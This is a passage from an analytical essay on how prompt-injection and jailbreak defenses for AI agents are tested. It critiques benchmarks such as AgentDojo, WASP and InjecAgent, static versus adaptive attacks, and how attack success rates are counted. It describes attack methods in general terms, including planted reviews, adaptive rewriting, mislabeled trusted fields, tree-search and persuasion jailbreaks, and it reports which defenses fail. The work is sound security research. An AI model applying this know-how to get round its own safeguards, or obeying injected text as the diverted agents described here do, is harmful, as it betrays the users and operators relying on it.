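This is a good reason to leave the attack out of the design, but the attack can still do harm. If the user takes the advice and books the hotel, the attacker gets a booking that FIDES would have stopped the agent from making after it read the reviews. The user can check first, and people have always had to deal with fake reviews, but a recommendation in the agent's own words hides its source, unlike a quoted review. Microsoft tells developers they can do without FIDES when the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That seems fine for hotel tips, but if an agent tells an accountant which bank account to pay, a wrong answer could do as much damage as a wrong action.

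The benchmark's scoring further complicates this example. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports a single successful attack on its own defense, TACIT, across all of AgentDojo. The agent booked the hotel the user had asked for, but it also quoted the reviews in full, including a planted recommendation of another hotel. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because it checks for matching text, though few people would say the attacker had taken control of the agent.

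Something similar probably happened in the FIDES test. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists 20 user tasks and 7 injection tasks in the travel suite, so the hotel attack accounts for 20 cases. The variable-passing planner with policies recorded 14 successful attacks in that suite, although it never reads untrusted text and so could not have been persuaded by an injection. The hotel's name must have reached the answer because the planner inserted a review without reading it, or in some other way, such as by chance, since Costa and colleagues note that the planner sometimes guesses which hotel to recommend. The removed text-only cases therefore probably include scoring errors as well as real attacks that the defense does not address. Separating them would require reading each answer to see whether the agent endorsed the hotel or only mentioned it.

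None of this affected FIDES's own corrected count. The three successful attacks were all in Slack, and with policies on, no travel attacks succeeded even before any exclusions. The zero in travel may be partly due to how the agent presents its answers. In the paper's worked travel example, the reply contains only the name of the variable that holds the summary of the reviews. A real user would want to read the summary itself, which would include any planted praise that survived the summarizing.

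### Labels drawn from the benchmark's own attacks

Before running any attacks, Costa and colleagues had to decide which data to call untrusted, because AgentDojo has no such labels. To get a clear baseline, they labeled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection task targets it. If any attack uses the body of an email, for example, all email bodies are untrusted. They had also considered judging each source separately, because mail servers can authenticate a sender's address and an outsider cannot alter some timestamps.

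With this rule, every attack in the test arrives through a field that FIDES already labels as untrusted. The test can show whether the software tracks labels and enforces policies correctly, but not what happens when a label is wrong. In deployment, nobody has a list of the fields that future attackers will use, and an attacker who finds a field wrongly labeled as trusted can pass instructions directly to the main model. The corrected result of zero successful attacks therefore assumes perfect labels. Kolluri and colleagues openly state that the guarantee holds when the data is "appropriately labeled" and the policies are correct.

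The rule also affects usefulness, because fields that no benchmark attack targets count as trusted and the agent can use them freely. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if it sees a suspicious transaction. Transaction descriptions are untrusted, but amounts and dates are trusted. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which FIDES allowed because the conversation was still trusted. But a stranger who sends the user money chooses the amount, and although a number can carry far less information than a sentence, here it could still trigger an action. In other cases the rule is stricter than a real deployment might be, since it treats emails from close colleagues as untrusted, just like those from strangers.

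A developer could instead label data by who can write it. Kolluri and colleagues did this when they tested Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES, with WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. They marked all user-written posts and issue descriptions as untrusted and the website's own buttons and menus as trusted. They counted an attack as successful even if it only diverted the agent from its task. Across four models, attacks on the basic agent succeeded between 14.6% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model and website. No attack on Prudentia succeeded. This is better evidence about deployment, because a developer could apply the same labelling rule without knowing the attacks. But the tasks were easy to protect, because the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post and never needed to read the untrusted text.

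Developers who use the product must label their own data, and they may forget some of it. Microsoft's launch post warns that the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation describes a safer default, which treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted but still public. Under either default, if a developer forgets to label a tool that reads secrets, the confidentiality check will let those secrets out.

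### The claim and the two counts

Costa and colleagues deserve credit for printing both counts, explaining each reason for removal with an example, and describing the labelling rule. *Render Before Reading* makes a similar exclusion earlier in the process. Every attacker's goal in its AgentDojo test is a tool call, so text-only attacks never enter the count. The paper discloses this rule in its appendix but reports no result with text-only attacks included, so readers can't tell how much difference the rule makes.

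The FIDES paper's headline claim is broader than its evidence. The introduction states that, with appropriate policies, FIDES "stops all prompt injection attacks in the benchmark suite". But that suite includes the hotel attack, which the appendix states FIDES does not protect against, and the calendar attack, which the policy allows. A later summary claims only that enforcement prevents all attacks "that violate the designed policies", which is accurate but would be true of any correctly enforced policy. The results support an intermediate claim that, with every attacked field labelled as untrusted, FIDES stopped all the attacks that needed a forbidden tool call.

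The broader claim is the one that spread. Rebholz writes that FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in Microsoft's tests and does not mention the removed cases. Kolluri and colleagues use AgentDojo again with the same policies. They give no count of successful attacks on it and write that none succeed "by design". Their statement of scope excludes jailbreaks, direct prompt injection and malicious tool descriptions, but does not mention text-only attacks.

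## Unstated exclusions: fixed attack lists and attackers who do not adapt

The FIDES researchers explained why they removed cases. But the attack text in their test came from AgentDojo, whose developers wrote it before FIDES existed, and nobody rewrote it to get around FIDES. A list of attacks fixed before testing the defense is called a static attack set. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attack to the defense.

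### What a fixed list leaves out

A team that tests only with a fixed set of attacks excludes every attacker who adapts. If the team says so, this is a stated exclusion. *AutoDojo*, for example, states that its attacker does not know which defense the agent runs and learns only how often an injection succeeded. Readers who expect better-informed attackers can therefore tell that its attack success rates may be too low for them.

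More often, the limit shows only in the choice of test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a threat model it calls standard for defenses such as CaMeL and FIDES, which enforce rules outside the model. Under this threat model, the attacker knows the whole system, including the defense, and can keep adjusting the attack. Yet most of these defenses' headline results come from static benchmarks. A reader who checked only the threat model would think the tests covered a much stronger attacker than they did.

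Any measured attack success rate is only a lower bound on what the best permitted attack would achieve, and the gap can be especially wide with a fixed attack list. Developers have usually seen the list, since the popular ones are public. They can bring the success rate on it down to zero without stopping many other attacks, for instance by training a filter on the kinds of phrases it contains. A low rate on the list is then weak evidence that the defense would stop other attacks.

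### Twelve published defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; later published at USENIX Security) provides the best-known evidence on the size of this gap. It tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three worked by changing the prompt, three by training the model, four by filtering, and two by relying on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

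The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% on AgentDojo to 96%. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every case. MELON is one of the two defenses that depend on secrecy, so it can be used to test whether the original result would have held under a stated assumption of secrecy. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers with a full description of it succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but most of the failure did not depend on the attacker knowing the defense.

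The following results are all for 80 AgentDojo cases and an automated attacker:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
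| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static column for GPT-5 Mini is zero in every row, including the one with no defense. Testing a new defense on that model with that list would have given 0% even if the defense did nothing. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret without the undefended rate. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack still worked fairly often against several defenses, so a near-zero rate on one model may not carry over to another.

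PIGuard held up best of the defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates don't rank the defenses, because they used different benchmarks and attack methods for different defenses and chose the method they thought most likely to work on each. This is a fair way to refute claims of robustness but not to compare products. They also excluded defenses that plan the agent's actions before reading untrusted content, such as CaMeL, from the automated attack on AgentDojo, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the selected cases. The study therefore doesn't show that adaptive attacks break every defense.

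### An adaptive test that others can rerun

*AutoDojo* replaces the fixed list of attacks with a fixed procedure for generating them. A language model proposes an injection, the defended agent runs with it, and the model revises the injection based on how many cases it succeeded on. The process stops after six rounds. The injection also has to work across several different user requests, because an attacker who plants text on a web page rarely knows what the next visitor will ask their agent to do.

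The researchers ran this against ten defenses and five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks, which make 389 attack cases. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, with benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it:

| Defense | Benign utility | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
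| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first three defenses are filters, and the other four restrict what the agent does. PIGuard looks safer than Progent on the static list but fails more than three times as often against the adaptive attacker.

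The researchers also tried PIGuard with a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The static attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases even without a defense. PIGuard reduced that to 0% but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of the banking ones, both higher than the static attack's success rate without a defense. An operator who relied on the static test would have lost more than a third of the agent's useful work for a 0% success rate that does not hold when the attacker adapts.

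In a few rows the adaptive rate is lower than the static one because the procedure had to return a new injection, even when an old one worked better. The researchers did this to isolate what adaptation adds, and they acknowledge that a real attacker could reuse the old text. So the higher of the two rates is the better guide for each defense (8.2% for Progent and 6.4% for ROPE). It is still a lower bound, since different attacks may succeed on different cases.

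The rates are far below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and attackers' advantages differed. Attackers in the earlier study could see a filter's confidence score and had up to 800 tries per case. Surprisingly, more information did not help *AutoDojo*, whose success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when the researchers revealed why each injection had failed and what PIGuard's internal scores were. The revised injections got past the filter more easily but were worse at persuading the agent. A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the defense is good or the attacker adapted badly.

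### One defense, three attackers

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) made the attacker stronger in stages while keeping each defense the same. They tested their own defense, the Sanitizer, which uses a language model to rewrite each tool result without suspicious instructions, and PromptArmor, which uses one to find injections and cut them out. The first stage used AgentDojo's existing attack. The second used seven new templates that disguise the injection as harmless information. In the third, a language model given information about the defense revised the attack over ten rounds. Each later stage tried only the cases where the previous stage's attack had failed.

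These are the results on AgentDojo's Slack tasks:

| Defense | Existing attack | Added by new templates | Added by adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

In PromptArmor's collapse, 64 of the 67.5 added points came from the second stage, which was another fixed list. People usually cite this kind of collapse to show that adaptive testing matters, but a broader static set would have exposed PromptArmor's weakness to an unfamiliar style of attack with little extra effort. The Sanitizer better shows what adaptation adds, since more than half of its failures appeared only when the attacker could respond to it. The two methods may overlap somewhat, because an adaptive attacker who went first might have found many of the same weaknesses as the templates.

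The paper's abstract states that the defense "achieves perfect security" on four public benchmarks. With the Sanitizer in place, the attack success rate was 0% on AgentDojo but 16.3% on Agent Security Bench, another of the four. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the 16.3% to the way that benchmark counts successes. To their credit, they treat the zeros mainly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, and they propose the staged attack as a remedy. However, the abstract does not report that attack's 30% success rate against the same defense.

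### Defenses that enforce rules

Results for filters may not apply to defenses that limit which actions an agent can take. An attacker can get an injection past a filter by rewording it, but getting past action limits requires finding a harmful action that the rules permit or a source that they wrongly list as trusted.

There has been little adaptive testing of such defenses so far, but the results in *AutoDojo* are encouraging. Across all five models, neither the static nor the adaptive attack succeeded against CaMeL in more than 1.8% of cases. All the successes were in the travel tasks, which include the text-only hotel recommendation that CaMeL does not claim to stop. DRIFT did worse under adaptive attack, and *AutoDojo* notes that it relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. ROPE, which tracks where sensitive values come from, also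 resisted the attacks well, though several of the *AutoDojo* researchers developed it.

But this attacker could only rewrite text in the places AgentDojo had already marked for injections. It never looked for a mislabeled source, which the FIDES test did not cover either. The low rates show that clever wording doesn't help much against these defenses, but they don't show whether an attacker could succeed by targeting the defenses' rules and labels.

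*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested Progent with a more targeted, adaptive attack, aimed at the language model that writes Progent's rules and can widen them during a task. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% of the time with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. Progent's developers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks.

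The average does not show that the better attack differed by application. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the standard one in banking (3.7% against 1.9%) but much worse in Slack (4.2% against 10.8%). Neither attack succeeded on the office tasks, even without a defense. An attacker who picked the better attack for each application would average at least 4.8%, more than either attack achieved alone.

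The researchers suspect that making the injection look harmless to Progent also made it less persuasive to the agent. They did not test this by running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so the 2.6% could reflect a strong defense or a weak attack. They acknowledge this and describe the result as consistent with Progent being a harder target, but not as proof. Their caution is welcome because their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle.

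*INFUSE* (2026) reported a less favorable result for its own adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. It compared each adaptation with an undefended agent on 200 cases for each of five models and found no statistically significant reduction in attack success. But its version of CaMeL only checked the commands an agent runs, and lacked the original's separate interpreter and quarantined model. The paper limits its conclusion to these adaptations, and the result does not show that CaMeL itself was broken.

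### The case for fixed lists

Defenders can reasonably reply, first, that adaptive testing is expensive. Nasr and colleagues ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Even *AutoDojo*, which was designed to be cheap, reports single runs without confidence intervals because one pass through all the models and defenses was already expensive. A small team can run a static set of attacks in an afternoon and rerun it after every update, which makes it good for regression testing, or checking whether a change has brought back an old weakness.

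Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that most researchers withhold their attack code or attacker models for fear of misuse. They found only one public adaptive attacker they could rerun. It broke 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases on a Gemini model with external defenses on, while their own attacker broke 6. Their paper also reports both 11% and 17% as the share of one Gemini model's attacks that another resisted, in what appears to be the same experiment. The difference could be a misprint or ordinary variation between runs.

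The strongest objection is that an adaptive result depends on the attacker's skill. In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent take an unrelated but usually harmless action. They tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon without outside defenses. Three weaker Gemini models acted as attackers, and none succeeded in any scenario within 150 tries. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% with the full budget of 320 tries. A team with access only to the weaker attackers would have reported an adaptive attack success rate of 0%.

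Human attackers also vary. In the 29 scenarios tried by both people and the automated attack, Nasr and colleagues found that at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. The best single participant managed 75%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may now be close to its limit, because recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks from a large public contest. But those are transfer attacks, which people developed against other models, so replaying them is a static test. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* cites evidence from such a contest that attacks often fail to transfer between open and frontier models, so the low rate may be weak evidence of what the same people could do against the new models directly.

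These objections justify keeping static sets, but not using them to support claims about attackers in general. A static test can fully support a useful statement such as "None of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded." That may be close to what an operator wants to know if most of the expected attackers copy old attacks from the internet. A high attack success rate on a static set is also informative, because attackers don't need to adapt if the old attacks still work. Static sets are less reliable for comparing defenses, as the reversal between PIGuard and Progent shows.

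Shared platforms such as *PIArena* partly address this problem. *PIArena* classes eight earlier benchmarks as static and provides an adaptive attack that anyone can run on different defenses through the same software. The procedure and budget stay fixed, while the attack text can change. This benefit disappears if developers only replay previously generated attacks. *AutoDojo* comes with a library of such attacks, and a defense trained on that library could score zero on it for the same reason that earlier defenses scored zero on AgentDojo.

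A low success rate for an adaptive attacker is stronger evidence for a defense when the same attacker has succeeded against other targets under the same conditions. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker had a 0% success rate against CaMeL but succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense and 28.0% with PIGuard, so it was clearly capable of successful attacks. Progent's 2.6% has no such comparison.

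## Which cases are counted

Testers have to decide which runs belong in the denominator. In the email example at the start, one run crashed before the agent read the attack, and leaving it out raised the rate from 40% to 44%. Some tests lose most of their runs this way, and the result then depends almost entirely on how the testers count them.

### Runs that fail

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases, made by pairing 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a planted review tells the agent to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the booking tool. Attacks that steal data take two steps, because the agent has to fetch the data and then email it to the attacker.

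Weaker models often failed to produce a usable next step. Zhan and colleagues class an output as invalid if it departs from the required format, needlessly repeats the user's tool call, or contains nothing of substance. They calculate two rates. ASR-all is the number of successes divided by all cases, and ASR-valid is the number of successes divided by the valid outputs. If *v* is the share of outputs that are valid,

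$$\mathrm{ASR\text{-}all} = v \times \mathrm{ASR\text{-}valid}$$

These are some of the results for the plain version of the attack:

| Agent's model | Valid outputs | ASR-valid | ASR-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 1.7% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 24.1% | 87.4% | 21.1% |
| Llama2-70B | 45.1% | 86.9% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned to use tools | 99.9% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

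Over all cases, Qwen-7B looks slightly safer than GPT-4, but among valid outputs, attacks on it succeed nearly four times as often. Llama2-13B has the lowest ASR-all in the table, but its ASR-valid is 50%, which works out to nine successes in 18 valid outputs.

Zhan and colleagues consider ASR-valid the more accurate measure, since an agent that writes gibberish hasn't resisted the attack. For that reason, 0.9% shouldn't be read as security, but 18 outputs are too few to support a claim of 50%. A range represents the uncertainty better. If every invalid output had been valid, the success rate would lie between ASR-all (if none of them were successes) and ASR-all plus 1 − *v* (if all of them were). For GPT-4 that range is 23.3% to 24.5%, so the choice of rate hardly matters. The range is 21% to 97% for Qwen-7B and 1% to 99% for Llama2-13B, so the test provides almost no information about how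 well Llama2-13B resists injections.

The invalid outputs are not a random sample. Llama2-13B produced only valid outputs when nobody attacked it, so the planted text itself probably caused the invalid ones. ASR-valid does not show that anyone who can post a review can stop the agent from working, which an operator would want to know. It also excludes cases in which the agent only repeated the user's tool call. Zhan and colleagues say they cannot class such outputs as successful or unsuccessful attacks, but at that point the agent had not done what the attacker wanted.

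Anyone who reuses InjecAgent needs to say which rate they report. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports "ASR-total", but Zhan and colleagues give a "Total" column for each of the two rates, so the label alone doesn't show which rate is meant.

Testers can avoid the problem by reporting failure as a separate outcome. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, did this for agents that operate a desktop by looking at the screen. On 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces a real value with a false one, such as a lookalike email address, they counted how often the agent achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. With a version of CaMeL adapted to desktops and Qwen3.8-27B as the planning model, no attack succeeded, but 81.2% of runs ended in failure. Their own defense also had no successful attacks, with 49.1% failures, so the attack success rate alone would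 not have distinguished the two defenses.

### Agents too clumsy to finish the attack

An agent can also follow an injected instruction but fail to complete the attack. The benchmark *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate such failures from completed attacks. Its 84 cases run on working copies of GitLab and Reddit and combine 21 attacker goals, two user tasks per site and two ways of delivering the injection. The attacker might want the agent to delete a project or change the email address on the user's account.

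The intermediate rate is the share of cases in which the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, as judged by a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. The end-to-end rate is the share in which the agent completed the attacker's goal, and a fixed rule checks this on the website afterwards. Here are four of the agents:

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
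|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, text and marked screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| OpenAI o1, tool calling | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

The injection diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 of 84 cases, but the model never completed an attack, so it appears perfectly safe when only completed attacks are counted. It also finished fewer than a third of the users' tasks, which were as simple as leaving a comment. Evtimov and colleagues call this kind of safety "security through incompetence". The chance of a completed attack is the chance of diversion multiplied by the chance that a diverted agent completes the attack, and only the chance of diversion reflects resistance to injections. The o1 agent completed about one in five of the attacks that diverted it.

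Other evidence supports the diagnosis. With no attacker present, the agents that Evtimov and colleagues tested on ordinary multi-step tasks on the same two websites completed between 2% and 21% of them. The researchers also excluded one o1 setup from their analysis because the model never learned to write its actions in the required format. If they had included it, this broken agent would probably have had one of the best security results.

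Protection that comes from an agent's incompetence should weaken as models become more skilled, unless they also become harder to divert. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, reran WASP with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working through a browser with no added defense, completed every user task. No injection diverted it on GitLab, and 25% did on the Reddit copy, but none of those attacks succeeded. This agent could clearly do multi-step work, so incompetence is a much less likely explanation for the failed attacks than it was for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks more like the older agents. With both a browser and direct access to the websites' functions, it was diverted in 52.8% of the Reddit cases, completed none of the attacks and finished only 27.8% of the user tasks.

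What Chow and colleagues can claim for their own defense, Baya, depends on which of the two rates they use. Baya writes a complete program for the task before it opens the website. Their abstract reports an attack success rate of 0% for Baya, against 16.2% and 25.5% for two ordinary agents. Both baseline figures are averages of the intermediate rate. Measured by completed attacks, the agent with 25.5% scores 0% with every model on both websites, and the agent with 16.2% has a single result above zero, two successes in 36 cases. By that measure, the test could hardly have shown any benefit from Baya.

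Kolluri and colleagues also count diversion as attack success on WASP, and describe this as erring on the side of caution. Counting diversion makes it harder for a defense to reach zero, but it also raises the rate for the undefended agent, which makes the defense look more impressive by comparison. Diversion is probably the better measure of whether a defense works, though few of the successes counted against the undefended agent helped the attacker.

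A test can also remove the agent's skill from the measurement by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on a sandbox for browser agents, reran WASP and found end-to-end attack success rates below 17% for o1 and below 7% for the other models. It judged such weak attacks useless for testing a defense, so it replaced the agent with scripts that directly carried out each of the 12 attacker goals on GitLab. The sandbox blocked all 12. This method works for defenses that restrict actions, but not for those that train the model to ignore injections. For trained models, a tester could give the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the request, a failed attack on that goal is not evidence of resistance.

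### Runs in which the agent never reads the attack

Some WASP cases may not test anything. In one GitLab task, the user asks the agent to comment "we are working on it" on an issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the injection. The paper describes a browser agent that hides untrusted parts of a page from its main model. Its researchers changed the task so that the agent has to read the description, because the right comment now depends on whether it mentions critical data loss.

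Exposure to the injected text seems to make a large difference to how often attacks succeed. Seip and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Luna with no added defense. Attacks succeeded in 3 of 42 tasks (7%) adapted from WASP, where the agent could finish every task without reading the injection. They succeeded in 25 of 65 tasks (38%) from another benchmark, where the injection is mixed in with instructions the agent needs. The attacks also differed in other ways, so exposure may not explain the whole gap. Pooling the two sets would give 26% and hide the difference.

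### Many weak attacks and a few strong ones

The same thing happens when a test mixes strong attacks with weak ones. Suppose testers make 900 attempts with an old trick that works 0.2% of the time and 100 attempts with a method that works 11% of the time. They can expect 1.8 + 11 = 12.8 successes in 1,000 attempts, or about 1.3%. But an attacker who knows the better method succeeds 11% of the time. A reader who looks only for exclusions will miss this problem, because the testers excluded nothing.

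The gap between attack methods can be even wider than in this example. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that InjecAgent's fixed attacks never succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while the best attacker model they trained succeeded 97% of the time. A tester could report almost any average between 0% and 97% by choosing how many attempts of each kind to run.

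In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests using four kinds of automated jailbreak. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Iterative rewriting revises a request repeatedly in response to refusals. Persuasion reframes a request once, for instance by appealing to authority. The fourth kind, fixed disguises, includes ciphers, encodings and stock role-play prompts.

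| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 667 / 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 / 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 / 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Iterative rewriting | 333 / 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 / 3,766 (4.7%) | not run |
| Persuasion | 235 / 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 / 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 / 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed disguises | 80 / 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 / 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

These figures come from the revised version of the study, which counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models classify the reply as harmful. The first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, appeared in June 2026 and required only a majority of three judges. It reported 11.5% for the strongest search against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5.

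Franco does not pool the four methods. Pooling them would give 1,315 successes in 66,954 attempts for Opus 4.8, or 2.0%, and 620 in 66,374 for Fable 5, or 0.9%. Both rates are less than a quarter of what tree search achieved. They also depend on the number of fixed disguises, which make up 70% of the attempts because Franco tried six on every request. With one disguise per request, succeeding at the same rate, the pooled rate for Opus 4.8 would have been 4.5%. Pooling would also mix different units, since a whole tree search and a single disguised prompt each count as one attempt.

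A more useful number would be the share of requests on which at least one method succeeded, but the published counts give only a range for it. For Opus 4.8, it is at least 8.5%, the result for tree search alone, and at most 16.8%, which would require all 1,315 successes to involve different requests. For Fable 5, the range is 5.0% to 7.9%.

An average can mislead even when it weights each attack method equally. To compare the three models fairly, Franco pools the results of tree search and persuasion, both of which he ran on every request against every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5 (2.7%), followed by Opus 4.8 (5.8%) and Fable 5.1 (8.2%), though Fable 5.1's rank is less certain because it faced a newer attacker model. Fable 5's 2.7% is the midpoint between one method that works 5.0% of the time and another that hardly works.

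The mix of requests also affects the results. Franco's list has 55 subcategories, each with 28 to 599 requests. On psychological manipulation, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1, more than five times its average. For a company building a counseling app, that figure is more relevant than the average.

Invalid outputs also affect Franco's results. In the tree-search and persuasion runs, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate against both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore comes mostly from its empty replies. Under persuasion, the gap remains, at 0.7% for Fable 5 and 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

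Empty replies are a real advantage for anyone worried about harmful answers reaching the public, because they give the attacker nothing. For that concern, the rate over all attempts is the right one, provided the empty replies were refusals, as Franco takes them to be, and not technical errors. The rate among answered attempts suggests the risk that might follow if Anthropic made the model less reluctant to answer. The study includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Fable 5 also gives empty replies to those.

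### Faults in the benchmark

Some benchmarks contain broken cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who developed the Sanitizer, checked the benchmarks they had used and corrected two.

Agent Security Bench has the agent split each user task into two parts and choose tools for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent picked it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent uses that tool. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended GPT-4o agent choose freely from the full set of tools, including the attackers' tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. Most of the original successes therefore came from the benchmark adding the attacker's tool, not from the planted text. The higher rate might still apply to an attacker who can install tools in the agent, but that attacker is much stronger than one who can only write a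 web page or a review.

Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote information that the user's task required, such as the items and amounts on a bill the agent was supposed to pay. No agent could then complete the task, even if it ignored the attacker. Some of the scoring was also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sent the right summary and then a second message failed.

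After Bhagwatkar and colleagues fixed both problems, the undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack (the share of user tasks it completed during an attack) rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The fault also affected results for defended agents, because a filter that deletes an injection cannot restore the bill that the injection replaced. Part of the loss that papers attributed to attacks or defenses was therefore due to missing data.

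Benchmark errors can also make an agent look more secure than it is. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the attacker instructions for InjecAgent, about 30% lacked details that the harmful tool needed. One told the agent to sell Bitcoin without naming the currency to sell it for, so even a fully compromised agent would have had to stop and ask. Zhan and colleagues read through the instructions and repaired these cases by hand. Otherwise, they would have counted as attacks the agent had resisted. Because errors can push a reported rate either way, no rule of thumb can safely correct an old result, and the test has to be rerun on the repaired benchmark.

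### The harmless cases

The attack success rate doesn't measure whether an agent completes ordinary tasks, so a defense can improve it by preventing the agent from doing anything. Evtimov and colleagues note that an agent that ignores its user and stops immediately has perfect security. Careful researchers therefore report benign utility alongside the attack success rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured both metrics for a standard injection detector and for their Sanitizer, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. They used AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of realistic conversational tasks to which they added attacks that steal data.

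| Benchmark | Defense | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo | Injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| τ-bench | Injection detector | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | Sanitizer | 59.1% | 0.0% |

On AgentDojo, the detector cut successful attacks by a factor of seven but also halved the useful work, a larger loss than *AutoDojo* measured for PIGuard. On τ-bench, it stopped every attack but also blocked almost all the useful work. The Sanitizer's 0% attack success rate on τ-bench is a far better result because it preserved much more of that work. On InjecAgent, the detector lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate from 8.3% to 3.1%, but the benchmark doesn't measure utility, so any loss of useful work is unknown.

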